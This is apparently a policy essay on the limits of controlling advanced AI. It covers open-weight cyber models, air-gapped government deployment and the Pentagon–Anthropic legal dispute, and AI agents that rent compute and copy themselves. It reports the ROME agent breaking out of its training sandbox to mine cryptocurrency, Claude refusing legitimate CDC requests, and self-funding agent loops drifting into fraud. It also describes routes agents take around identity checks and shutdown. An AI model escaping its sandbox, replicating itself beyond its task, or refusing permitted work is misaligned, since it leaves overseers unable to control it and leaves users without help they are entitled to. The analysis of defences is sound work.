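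They may have needed less than half of that. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August, four to five months after Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The paper shows that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, which is a lower bar than equalling Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's lag, counted back from August, would make GLM-5.3 about equal to closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. Whether or not it equals Mythos Preview, attackers can now download a model that does much of what Anthropic was worried about.

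Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, publishes the code of its security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to find the flaws and build working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer and steal saved passwords.

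This is a problem for Glasswing, whose participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Each fix they publish may show attackers where to find the flaw, and attackers no longer need Mythos to exploit it. Anthropic can renew the defenders' advantage by giving them each new model first, as it did with Mythos 5.2 in November. But a power company that takes six months to install an update will still be exposed when the next open-weight model comes out.

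## Air-gapped models and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic can vet the people who use Mythos, block their requests and close their accounts because the requests go through servers that it or a partner runs. Armed forces and intelligence agencies often won't accept this control. They want a model on their own closed network, where the developer can't read their requests or switch the model off during an operation.

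### What crosses an air gap

The strictest closed networks are air-gapped, so nobody outside can send requests to the model, copy its weights over the internet, or send commands to malicious software already installed there. An agent running inside can't email anyone or rent a server.

People and disks still go in and out of an air-gapped building. A technician could carry a 1 TB model out on a 4 TB portable drive, so the guards at the door matter more than they would at an ordinary data centre.

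New versions of the model also arrive on disks, and each behaves as its developer trained it to. An air gap therefore gives a customer only limited protection against a developer it distrusts.

The model's answers also leave the air-gapped network, because people have to act on them for the model to be useful. If the model writes a program with a security flaw and an engineer installs it on a public website, the flaw is on the internet. Someone could also leave with instructions for making a weapon, which may be short enough to memorise.

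### ROME

Many environments that developers call isolated allow some outgoing connections. In the report *Let It Flow* (2025, revised January 2026), a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba describes one such system, which it used to train an agent called ROME through reinforcement learning. Each task ran in its own sandbox, a closed environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the machine. The system could run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. A small program next to the sandboxes decided which outside connections to allow.

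During training, ROME connected to an outside computer without authorisation and began using the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. Nobody had asked it to do either. The team investigated after security alarms went off, then tightened the restrictions and changed the training to discourage such behaviour.

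An air gap would have stopped the connection. ROME could still have run mining software on the chips, but the mining would have earned nothing, because a miner has to send its results to the currency's network. The team probably allowed connections because programmers constantly download other people's code, and an agent learning to program needs to do the same. A developer can copy the most useful code onto an air-gapped network in advance, but the agent will then train on a narrower range of tasks.

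### Claude on government networks

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The best public account is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the government. Since March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic trains each model and hands it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. After that, Anthropic can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down.

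Some of these networks may not be air-gapped. The government has also approved Claude for cloud systems that hold unclassified information. But once Claude Gov is running on a Pentagon system, Anthropic cannot access that system, so it loses most of its service controls.

| | Claude through Anthropic's API | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | Anthropic | The Pentagon and its contractors |
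| Who can see requests | The customer and Anthropic | The customer's side only |
| Automatic safeguards | Can block a request | Give it a risk score, which Anthropic can't see |
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes, adapted to government work |
| How Anthropic enforces its usage rules | Blocks requests, closes accounts | Relies on the contract |
| Who decides when to install a new version | Anthropic | The Pentagon, after testing |

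Running a model on an air-gapped network makes the Pentagon more independent of Anthropic. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody in June 2026, but it could not have switched off a copy on a closed network. The Pentagon or its contractor also holds a copy of the weights. Someone with full access to the weights could train away the model's refusals, as a thief could, but a contractor's platform might let people run the model without giving them that access.

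Anthropic has little way of knowing whether the Pentagon follows its rules. The contract banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic would probably learn of a violation only from a contractor or the press. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic reportedly raised concerns about Claude's role with the defence software company Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon it had no objection to the use. But the Pentagon later cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

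### The contract that fell apart

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law.

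According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, Anthropic said in December that the Pentagon could call it in real time to request an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic meant this as a concession. Michael described it as giving the company "an approval role in the operational decision chain". An officer would understandably not want to have to call a software company for an exception during a battle.

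On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formalized on 3 March.

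### Could Anthropic interfere?

Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He repeated in a court declaration on 17 March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation.

Claude Gov runs on the Pentagon's side of the air gap, which makes this fear less reasonable than it would be for a model behind an API. Anthropic told the court that it had no way to reach a model there, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Michael's next declaration, a week after the first, discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

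The government's revised argument, that Anthropic could secretly train unwanted behaviour into a future model, is harder to rule out. Before approving a new version, the Pentagon and cloud providers test it on prompts like those they expect to use. These tests would easily reveal a model that refuses to analyse satellite photographs, for example, but could miss one that gives bad answers only in rare situations, because the testers would have to think of those situations. But the Pentagon controls when it installs a new model, and the government gave the court no evidence that the tests were inadequate. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

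Hegseth also told Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months while the department found a replacement. That makes more sense if he feared future versions of the model, since the Pentagon could keep using copies it had already tested. He would have had little reason to keep relying on Anthropic if he feared a shut-off at any moment.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws with different definitions of a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

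| | Section 3252, a law from the 2011 defence bill | Section 4713, from a 2018 procurement law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might interfere | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious additions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious additions, data theft or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
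| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

Lin held that section 3252 is about covert acts, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. A supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on a contract term. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. For example, its intelligence under secretary was supposed to provide a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided it instead. The day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

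In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority relied on the broader wording of section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude to prevent actions the company doesn't want, and that these had blocked requests from government users more than once. Good intentions made no difference under the 2018 law, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

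Some of those refusals came from the ordinary commercial product, which has different safeguards from Claude Gov. In 2025 it refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. The refusals show that a developer's choices can stop a government from doing its work. They are weaker evidence about whether Claude Gov would refuse a lawful military order, because the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

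At the hearing in May, Katsas asked the lawyers to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time" and consider that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that in the ruling, the majority answered Anthropic's point about access by saying that the company shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber".

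The majority's argument about updates has some merit. The lag measurements in the previous section suggest that, within months, a frozen copy of a leading model would be weaker than a model anyone can download. A military that wants to keep up therefore needs new versions and has to trust whoever trains them.

But the same argument applies to other developers, because they also train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. She read "manipulate" in light of the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded it covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it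 had in mind.

MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government urged the appeals court to treat the two designations as separate. The majority did so and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts disagreed more directly about free speech. Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, while the majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 without losing any Pentagon business.

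The judges also disagreed about whether the Pentagon could have done something milder. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose one. The majority accepted that ending the Pentagon's own contract wasn't enough, because contractors could still use Claude in work for the Pentagon, and checking every such use would be slow and expensive. Northern District of California records show that Michael's memo did not mention this concern about contractors. Still, any customer that wants to remove a particular model from its systems faces this practical problem, since it may not know which of its suppliers' products contain the model.

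Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court. That uncertainty is real, but on a closed network Anthropic can control existing copies only through a contract and whatever it has already trained into them. The Pentagon can test for trained-in behavior before it installs a copy.

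### Where the case stands

The appeals court's ruling leaves the section 4713 designation in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its information systems, including those its contractors run for it. Lin's ruling removed the other designation and Hegseth's much broader order that no military contractor do any business with Anthropic. The government had conceded that no statute authorised that order. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was likely to appeal.

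On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

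### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also keep a model away from outside customers by not selling it. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published on 24 November 2026, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some insiders think the problems are fixable, while others want training to stop.

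Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. ROME, for example, was still in training when it made its outside connection. Thieves can still try to steal an internal model's weights, and employees can still misuse it. Fewer outsiders will also test it. Researchers at Amazon found the technique that led to Fable 5's suspension, which they could not have done if the model had never left Anthropic.

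A company that keeps a model internal could use stricter custody controls, such as the air gap proposed in the draft SL5 security standard. But employees who want to use the model for research will also want it to read the company's code, run experiments on the company's chips and help build the next model. Each of these uses gives the model more access or lets its mistakes reach products the company sells. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back, and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases. Delaying a release gives a company more time to test the model, but its own staff may be using the model in the meantime.

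## AI agents that rent their own computing power

An AI agent that has some money and is not confined to an air-gapped network can rent a server, and a few companies now advertise to agents. Most checks on cloud computing are designed for customers who are people or companies, so it matters how much of the renting an agent can do by itself.

### What agents can already buy

On 25 March 2026 io.net, a marketplace for renting other people's GPUs, launched a service for AI agents. Its press release, published in The Green Sheet as *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026), describes agents starting GPU clusters, running jobs and adding or dropping capacity "without human intervention".

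In the process described in the company's manual, *Agent Cloud*, a person is needed only at the start, to get an API key from the dashboard of an io.net account and put it in the agent's settings. The agent can then search the catalogue, estimate a price, rent the chips, extend the rental and make payments without human involvement. If the account runs short of credit, io.net's server responds to the agent's request with a bill in a format called x402, for example for 3.82 USDC, a digital token worth a dollar. The agent sends exactly that amount and repeats its request.

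Io.net earns more if agents rent more, and it seems to have plenty of unused capacity. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, found that io.net listed 327,000 devices, of which 2,000 to 7,000 were active on a typical day. The 327,000 figure includes old registrations and fake devices from 2024.

Another company, General Compute, announced a cloud service where agents could sign up and get API keys by themselves, which would remove the remaining human step. The service was due in May 2026, according to Claw Times.

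In February Alby, which makes a bitcoin wallet, had reported a more complete case involving OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to a user's messages, files and accounts. An OpenClaw agent rented a server, set up a second agent and bought it access to a model. It paid over Lightning, a network for small, fast bitcoin payments. The server came from LNVPS and the model access from PayPerQ, neither of which checks customers' identities, according to *Self-Custody for You and Your AI*, the notes to a podcast interview with the Alby developer Roland Bewick.

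Bewick had already built the system that the first agent used to set up the second, and somebody had to supply the first bitcoin. Alby's *Bitcoin Payments in OpenClaw* explains the usual procedure, in which the user creates a connection in their own wallet and gives the agent the secret that controls it. In Alby's example purchase, the agent pays only after the user confirms.

Alby (2026) promoted the case as the first in which an agent created a "child" bot and paid for its own infrastructure over Lightning. The account comes from Alby itself, which gains customers if people decide their agents need bitcoin wallets. The purchases are plausible because each is a simple task for a current agent. But Alby doesn't claim that the agent earned the money it spent.

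### What the agent takes with it

An OpenClaw agent is mostly text. Its instructions, personality and memory are plain files, which OpenClaw adds to the prompt when it calls the model, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*. OpenClaw also wakes the agent about every 30 minutes, even if nobody has written to it.

*Personality self-replicators*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, estimates that the files that distinguish one agent from another total about 50 kilobytes. On a slow connection of 10 megabits per second, an agent could upload them in 0.04 seconds, while a terabyte of weights would take more than nine days.

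In the post's harmless example, Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to DigitalOcean, a cloud company. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her login to rent a server, downloads OpenClaw to it, copies its own files across and starts the program. The two BobClaws then send their requests to the same AI company's model.

The developer's protections for the weights worked in this example, because the weights never left its servers. A cap on outgoing data wouldn't block a 50-kilobyte transfer, and the files weren't on the developer's network anyway. Guarding the weights can stop a model from escaping, but an agent can move to another computer without taking the model. The developer can still use its service controls, because it processes every request that either BobClaw sends.

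An AI agent can run an open-weight model on rented chips. It can download the weights lawfully, so guarding model files doesn't stop it, and it has no account that a model provider could close. Controls on the chips don't stop it either, since rented chips pass a location check. But the agent depends on the company that rents out the chips, which can switch them off.

*Personality self-replicators* said in March that open-weight models were still too weak for this because they did badly at long tasks. A commenter predicted that this would change once the models matched the best closed ones of the time, such as Claude Opus 4.6, and expected that to happen within six to nine months. That was about right. By July GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, and stronger open-weight models have come out since.

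An agent can also run on computers it has taken over without permission. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that researchers in Canada and Britain achieved this in a test network in 2026, using an open-weight model. ROME, the Alibaba-linked agent that mined cryptocurrency, was a milder case because it misused hardware it was already training on. Checks on customers can't prevent a takeover, since nothing is sold. The owner keeps custody of the machine but loses the use of it to someone else. The defences are ordinary computer security measures, such as fixing flaws quickly and monitoring machines for unexplained activity.

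| How the agent runs | What it copies to a new machine | Custody control it avoids | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a model's API | About 50 KB of text and some payment keys | Guarding the weights | The model provider; the server's host |
| Open-weight model on rented chips | The same, plus public weights | Export and location controls on chips | The company renting out the chips |
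| On computers taken without permission | The same, plus public weights | The owner's possession of the machine | The owner, after noticing |

### Earning, paying and copying

Renting a server once is a long way from living off one's earnings. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what an agent would need in order to carry on after its owner lost interest or disappeared. They don't think any agent fully meets their definition yet, but they consider it a near-term possibility. The agent would repeat a loop:

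1. It earns money, for example by freelance programming or trading, and receives it in a cryptocurrency wallet whose keys it holds.
2. It pays for its model, its server and any tools.
3. When it has saved enough, it rents another machine, copies itself there and starts the copy, which does the same.

The agent would also have to adapt its methods as websites change their rules and old ways of making money stop working. Qu and colleagues imagine it testing each change before using it and undoing any that make things worse.

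An agent can fund itself if its expected revenue E[*R*] over some period, such as a week, is at least equal to its costs:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*<sub>inf</sub> + *C*<sub>tool</sub> + *C*<sub>cloud</sub> + *C*<sub>tx</sub> + *C*<sub>retry</sub>

An agent pays to run the model, use outside tools, rent servers, cover transaction fees and repeat failed work, so getting a job right on the third attempt means paying for all three attempts.

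For copying to keep a family of agents going, the copies have to start faster than people shut them down:

λ<sub>spawn</sub> > λ<sub>takedown</sub>

If all the copies call the same company's model, one decision by that company can stop them all at about the same time, however fast they had been multiplying. Average rates don't account for this possibility, so they make shutdown look like a continuing effort to keep the number of copies down.

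The developer could let each copy keep its own earnings, make all copies share one wallet, or tax each copy's earnings. Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed versions to appear first, because the developer makes money from them. This would help investigators a little, because they could follow the payments to a person.

The paper is frank about the obstacles. In a 2025 test called the Remote Labor Index, the best agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to an acceptable standard. That result is old by now, and models have improved a lot since. The other obstacles have less to do with any one score. An agent that works for weeks builds on its own earlier output, so a small mistake can spoil everything that follows. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right and the agent never corrects an error, it gets through 1,000 steps without one only 37% of the time:

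0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37

Real agents correct some errors, so this is too pessimistic, but they also introduce new ones when they rewrite their own instructions. Qu and colleagues add that existing tests seldom measure revenue and costs together, which makes it hard to tell whether a successful agent is also profitable.

### A budget for eight H100s

An AI agent might rent a standard server with eight H100 chips to run a large open-weight model. The chips have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for a model with about half a trillion parameters at one byte each. Their combined total processing performance (TPP) is about 127,000, roughly 1% of the level at which the November 2026 rule can require a licence.

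Rental prices for computing power vary from week to week and with the method of measurement. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a large difference in October between what customers paid and what providers advertised. Jeong (2026) reported in iNews24 that one rental price had risen 22% in the month to early September.

| Measure | One H100 per hour | Eight H100s per day | Eight H100s for 30 days |
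|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions, mid-October | $2.74 | $526 | $15,800 |
| Ornn trading platform, 7 September | $3.28 | $630 | $18,900 |
| Median advertised price, mid-October | $3.53 | $678 | $20,300 |

At the lowest of these prices, a week's rental costs about $3,700. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which would pay for nine hours of rental.

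The same $200 pays for much more if the agent uses somebody else's chips through an API. MiniMax reports that an agent can run on its M2.5 model for about a dollar an hour in some configurations. Running continuously for a week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 for a small server and other expenses. The model provider can cut off this kind of agent, which is also the cheapest kind to keep running.

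It would still multiply slowly. If the whole $32 were profit and a new copy needed $200 to start, each copy could afford another about every six weeks. If providers and hosts shut copies down after a month on average, the agents would die out.

Rented chips make more sense for an agent with better-paid work. Suppose a programming job pays $500 and keeps all eight chips busy for ten hours, at a cost of $219. The agent breaks even if the customer accepts its work at least 44% of the time:

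219 ÷ 500 ≈ 0.44

But a server can usually work on many requests at once. If this one could handle 20 jobs in the same ten hours, renting the chips would cost $11 per job, and the agent would break even if about one customer in 45 paid. In theory, even an agent with the 2.5% success rate of 2025 would have covered its rent.

In practice, an agent that disappointed 39 customers out of 40 would soon have none. The hard part of the budget is finding 20 people at a time who will pay a stranger $500 for work they could give to an open-weight model themselves. If an agent offers only a model that anyone can download, competitors will push its price down towards the cost of the chips.

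The writer Dwarkesh Patel, whom Clark quotes, expects good models to raise chip prices as well. He estimates that an H100 able to do a human software engineer's job would be worth more than $250,000 a year in rent, 15 times the going rate when he wrote. An agent without an owner would bid for chips against every company that wanted to run the same model.

An agent can avoid competition from respectable sellers by offering illegal services, which they won't sell. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent told only to make money might drift into spam or fraud after finding that they pay better. The agents that survive without an owner could therefore be disproportionately dishonest, even if most of their creators meant no harm.

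### Finding someone to hold responsible

Bewick wants agents to have their own wallets and accounts, because otherwise everything an agent does is tied to its owner's name. A separate wallet also limits losses, since an agent with $50 in its wallet can lose only that amount, far less than it could lose with its owner's credit card. But if the agent's accounts aren't tied to its owner, a seller with a complaint has nobody to contact.

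The obvious remedy is to require companies that rent out computers to verify their customers' identities, as the US proposed in 2024 for foreign customers of American cloud providers. This would stop an agent that has no identity document and can't borrow one from a person. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, complains that most AI platforms already require identity checks and manual top-ups, so an agent that runs out of credit overnight has to wait for a person to add more.

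Alice's agent would have no such trouble. DigitalOcean could have checked her passport and address, and both would still have been correct when BobClaw rented the second server. A check made when an account opens can't show who is using it a month later. An agent could also pay somebody to open an account. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a site where agents can already hire people for physical tasks.

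Some sellers, such as LNVPS, rent servers without asking for identification. A law could require every host to ask for it, but some hosts would be in countries that didn't enforce the law. It would also have to cover far more companies than the few that rent out large clusters, because an agent that uses a model through an API needs only a tiny server, and some of those are free. Once the agent has a server, the host may not check on it again. OneClickClaw, which hosts OpenClaw agents, promises in its *Terms of Service* not to monitor routinely after the first period. It investigates only if a server behaves unusually or someone reports abuse. That is a fair way to protect customers' privacy, but an agent that prompts no investigation could run for a long time.

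Making a named person answerable for each agent would give Alice a reason to watch BobClaw. If she had to pay for whatever it and its copies did, she might set a spending limit and check her bill. Wu notes that existing rules can already hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys, but that the law is harder to apply when the developer is anonymous and the agent runs on a decentralised network. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 ruling in which a Florida judge let a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide go ahead against the developers of a chatbot.

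After enough copying, the person may be hard to find or may have had little to do with the harm. One answer is to let people sue the agent itself, much as they can sue a company, and to make it carry insurance or post a bond. Qu and colleagues warn that a developer could then set up an agent with $100, let it do $1 million of damage and leave the victims to share the $100. They would rather let courts freeze an agent's money while keeping its developers, and others who helped or profited, liable. This seems better, and it could also reach a host that doesn't check its customers, at least if the host has property in a country whose courts would hear the case.

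An agent could carry an identifier, such as a cryptographic signature from a company that had checked its owner, so that a seller could look up who was responsible before accepting an order. A harmful agent could leave the identifier out and pass for an ordinary customer, so the scheme only works if sellers can recognise automated orders and refuse those without one. The secret key behind a signature is also a short piece of data, so BobClaw's copy would have it too, although someone might become suspicious if two servers used the same key at once. In Alice's case, the identifier would be genuine and would lead the seller to her, but she was asleep at the time.

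Payment records last longer than most evidence. Anyone can look up a USDC payment on a public blockchain, and the company that issues USDC can freeze the tokens at a particular address. Qu and colleagues stress that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level, but an agent that keeps its money in USDC still depends on that company. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, and individual Lightning payments don't appear on the public blockchain. A blockchain record shows only that one address paid another, so an investigator has to get a name from a seller or exchange that collected one. If the agent spends from its owner's account, the record includes a name, but the payment looks like one the owner made.

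The strongest remedy against an API agent is for the model provider to cut it off. The provider sees every request, and *Personality self-replicators* suggests that it look for the typical signs of such agents. But harmless OpenClaw agents also wake up every half hour at night, so the provider needs more than that pattern to suspect an agent. An account in a real person's name makes an agent look even more harmless. As with distillation, resellers can hide the real customer. If an agent buys its answers from PayPerQ, which doesn't require an account, the company that runs the model may see only PayPerQ as its customer. The provider could demand that resellers identify their customers or lose access. An agent that loses access to one model can also switch to another, and if it runs an open-weight model on rented chips, no model provider can cut it off.

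Hosts could do more than they do now. The post recommends that they look for servers that constantly call language models and watch those for signs of danger. But programs that open accounts, rent machines and copy files to them are common, and most belong to engineers doing their jobs. A host would probably do better to look for several signs together, such as a server that rents more servers, pays in cryptocurrency and has had no human login for weeks. Even then, the host would have to ask the customer before closing anything. If the customer never answered, that would be fairly good evidence that an AI agent was renting the server.

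### How worried to be

One can reasonably argue that little will come of this. A commenter on *Personality self-replicators* who runs an OpenClaw agent for research finds it "inherently fairly passive". Half the time, it won't do what he wants without asking permission first. He doubts he could make it support itself by crime, because the underlying model tends not to behave that way. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, from early 2026, calls the promise that OpenClaw could work around the clock "a mirage" and says it is unsafe without expert oversight.

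The market for agents' purchases may also be smaller than it looks. Bankless, which is enthusiastic about x402, describes activity on it as "both inflated and growing steadily". According to Qu and colleagues, most existing agents with their own wallets rely on a single source of income, typically issuing joke cryptocurrencies. That income depends on people finding the agent amusing, and presumably fewer people would pay for each new agent as such agents became common.

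An agent that wants customers also has to be easy to find. It needs a website or a profile, it has to deliver work, and dissatisfied people will report it. If it hides on obscure networks to make itself harder to shut down, customers will find it harder to hire. I think this is the sceptics' best point, though it applies less to an agent that sends out scams, because that agent contacts its victims itself.

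The post's author also thought serious harm from such agents in 2026 was unlikely, putting the chance below 20% in the comments, excluding scams that humans start. Another commenter gave about even odds that self-copying agents would appear by the end of the year, and argued that most would be welcome if they did. Trade is a much larger part of the economy than theft, the commenter reasoned, so most agents that supported themselves would be selling something people wanted.

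Qu and colleagues reply that an agent need not be profitable all the time or at everything. It can do one kind of work well and shut down its rented chips between jobs. They also think that a few such agents could do disproportionate harm, as early computer viruses did. The comparison is sobering because some viruses have been hard to remove. In 2021 police from eight countries seized the servers behind one called Emotet and made arrests, but it was spreading again within a year. However, Emotet had people who wanted it back, while an agent whose owner has lost interest would have to restore itself.

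Passivity is the least reliable of these reassurances, since it comes from how developers train their models, and anyone with an open-weight model can train it to behave differently. The economic doubts are more reliable. Someone could test them fairly cheaply by giving an agent a small server and $200, forbidding its owner to help, and counting its money after a month. The post proposes part of such a test, checking whether an agent can pay for its own hosting and keep itself running for a week.
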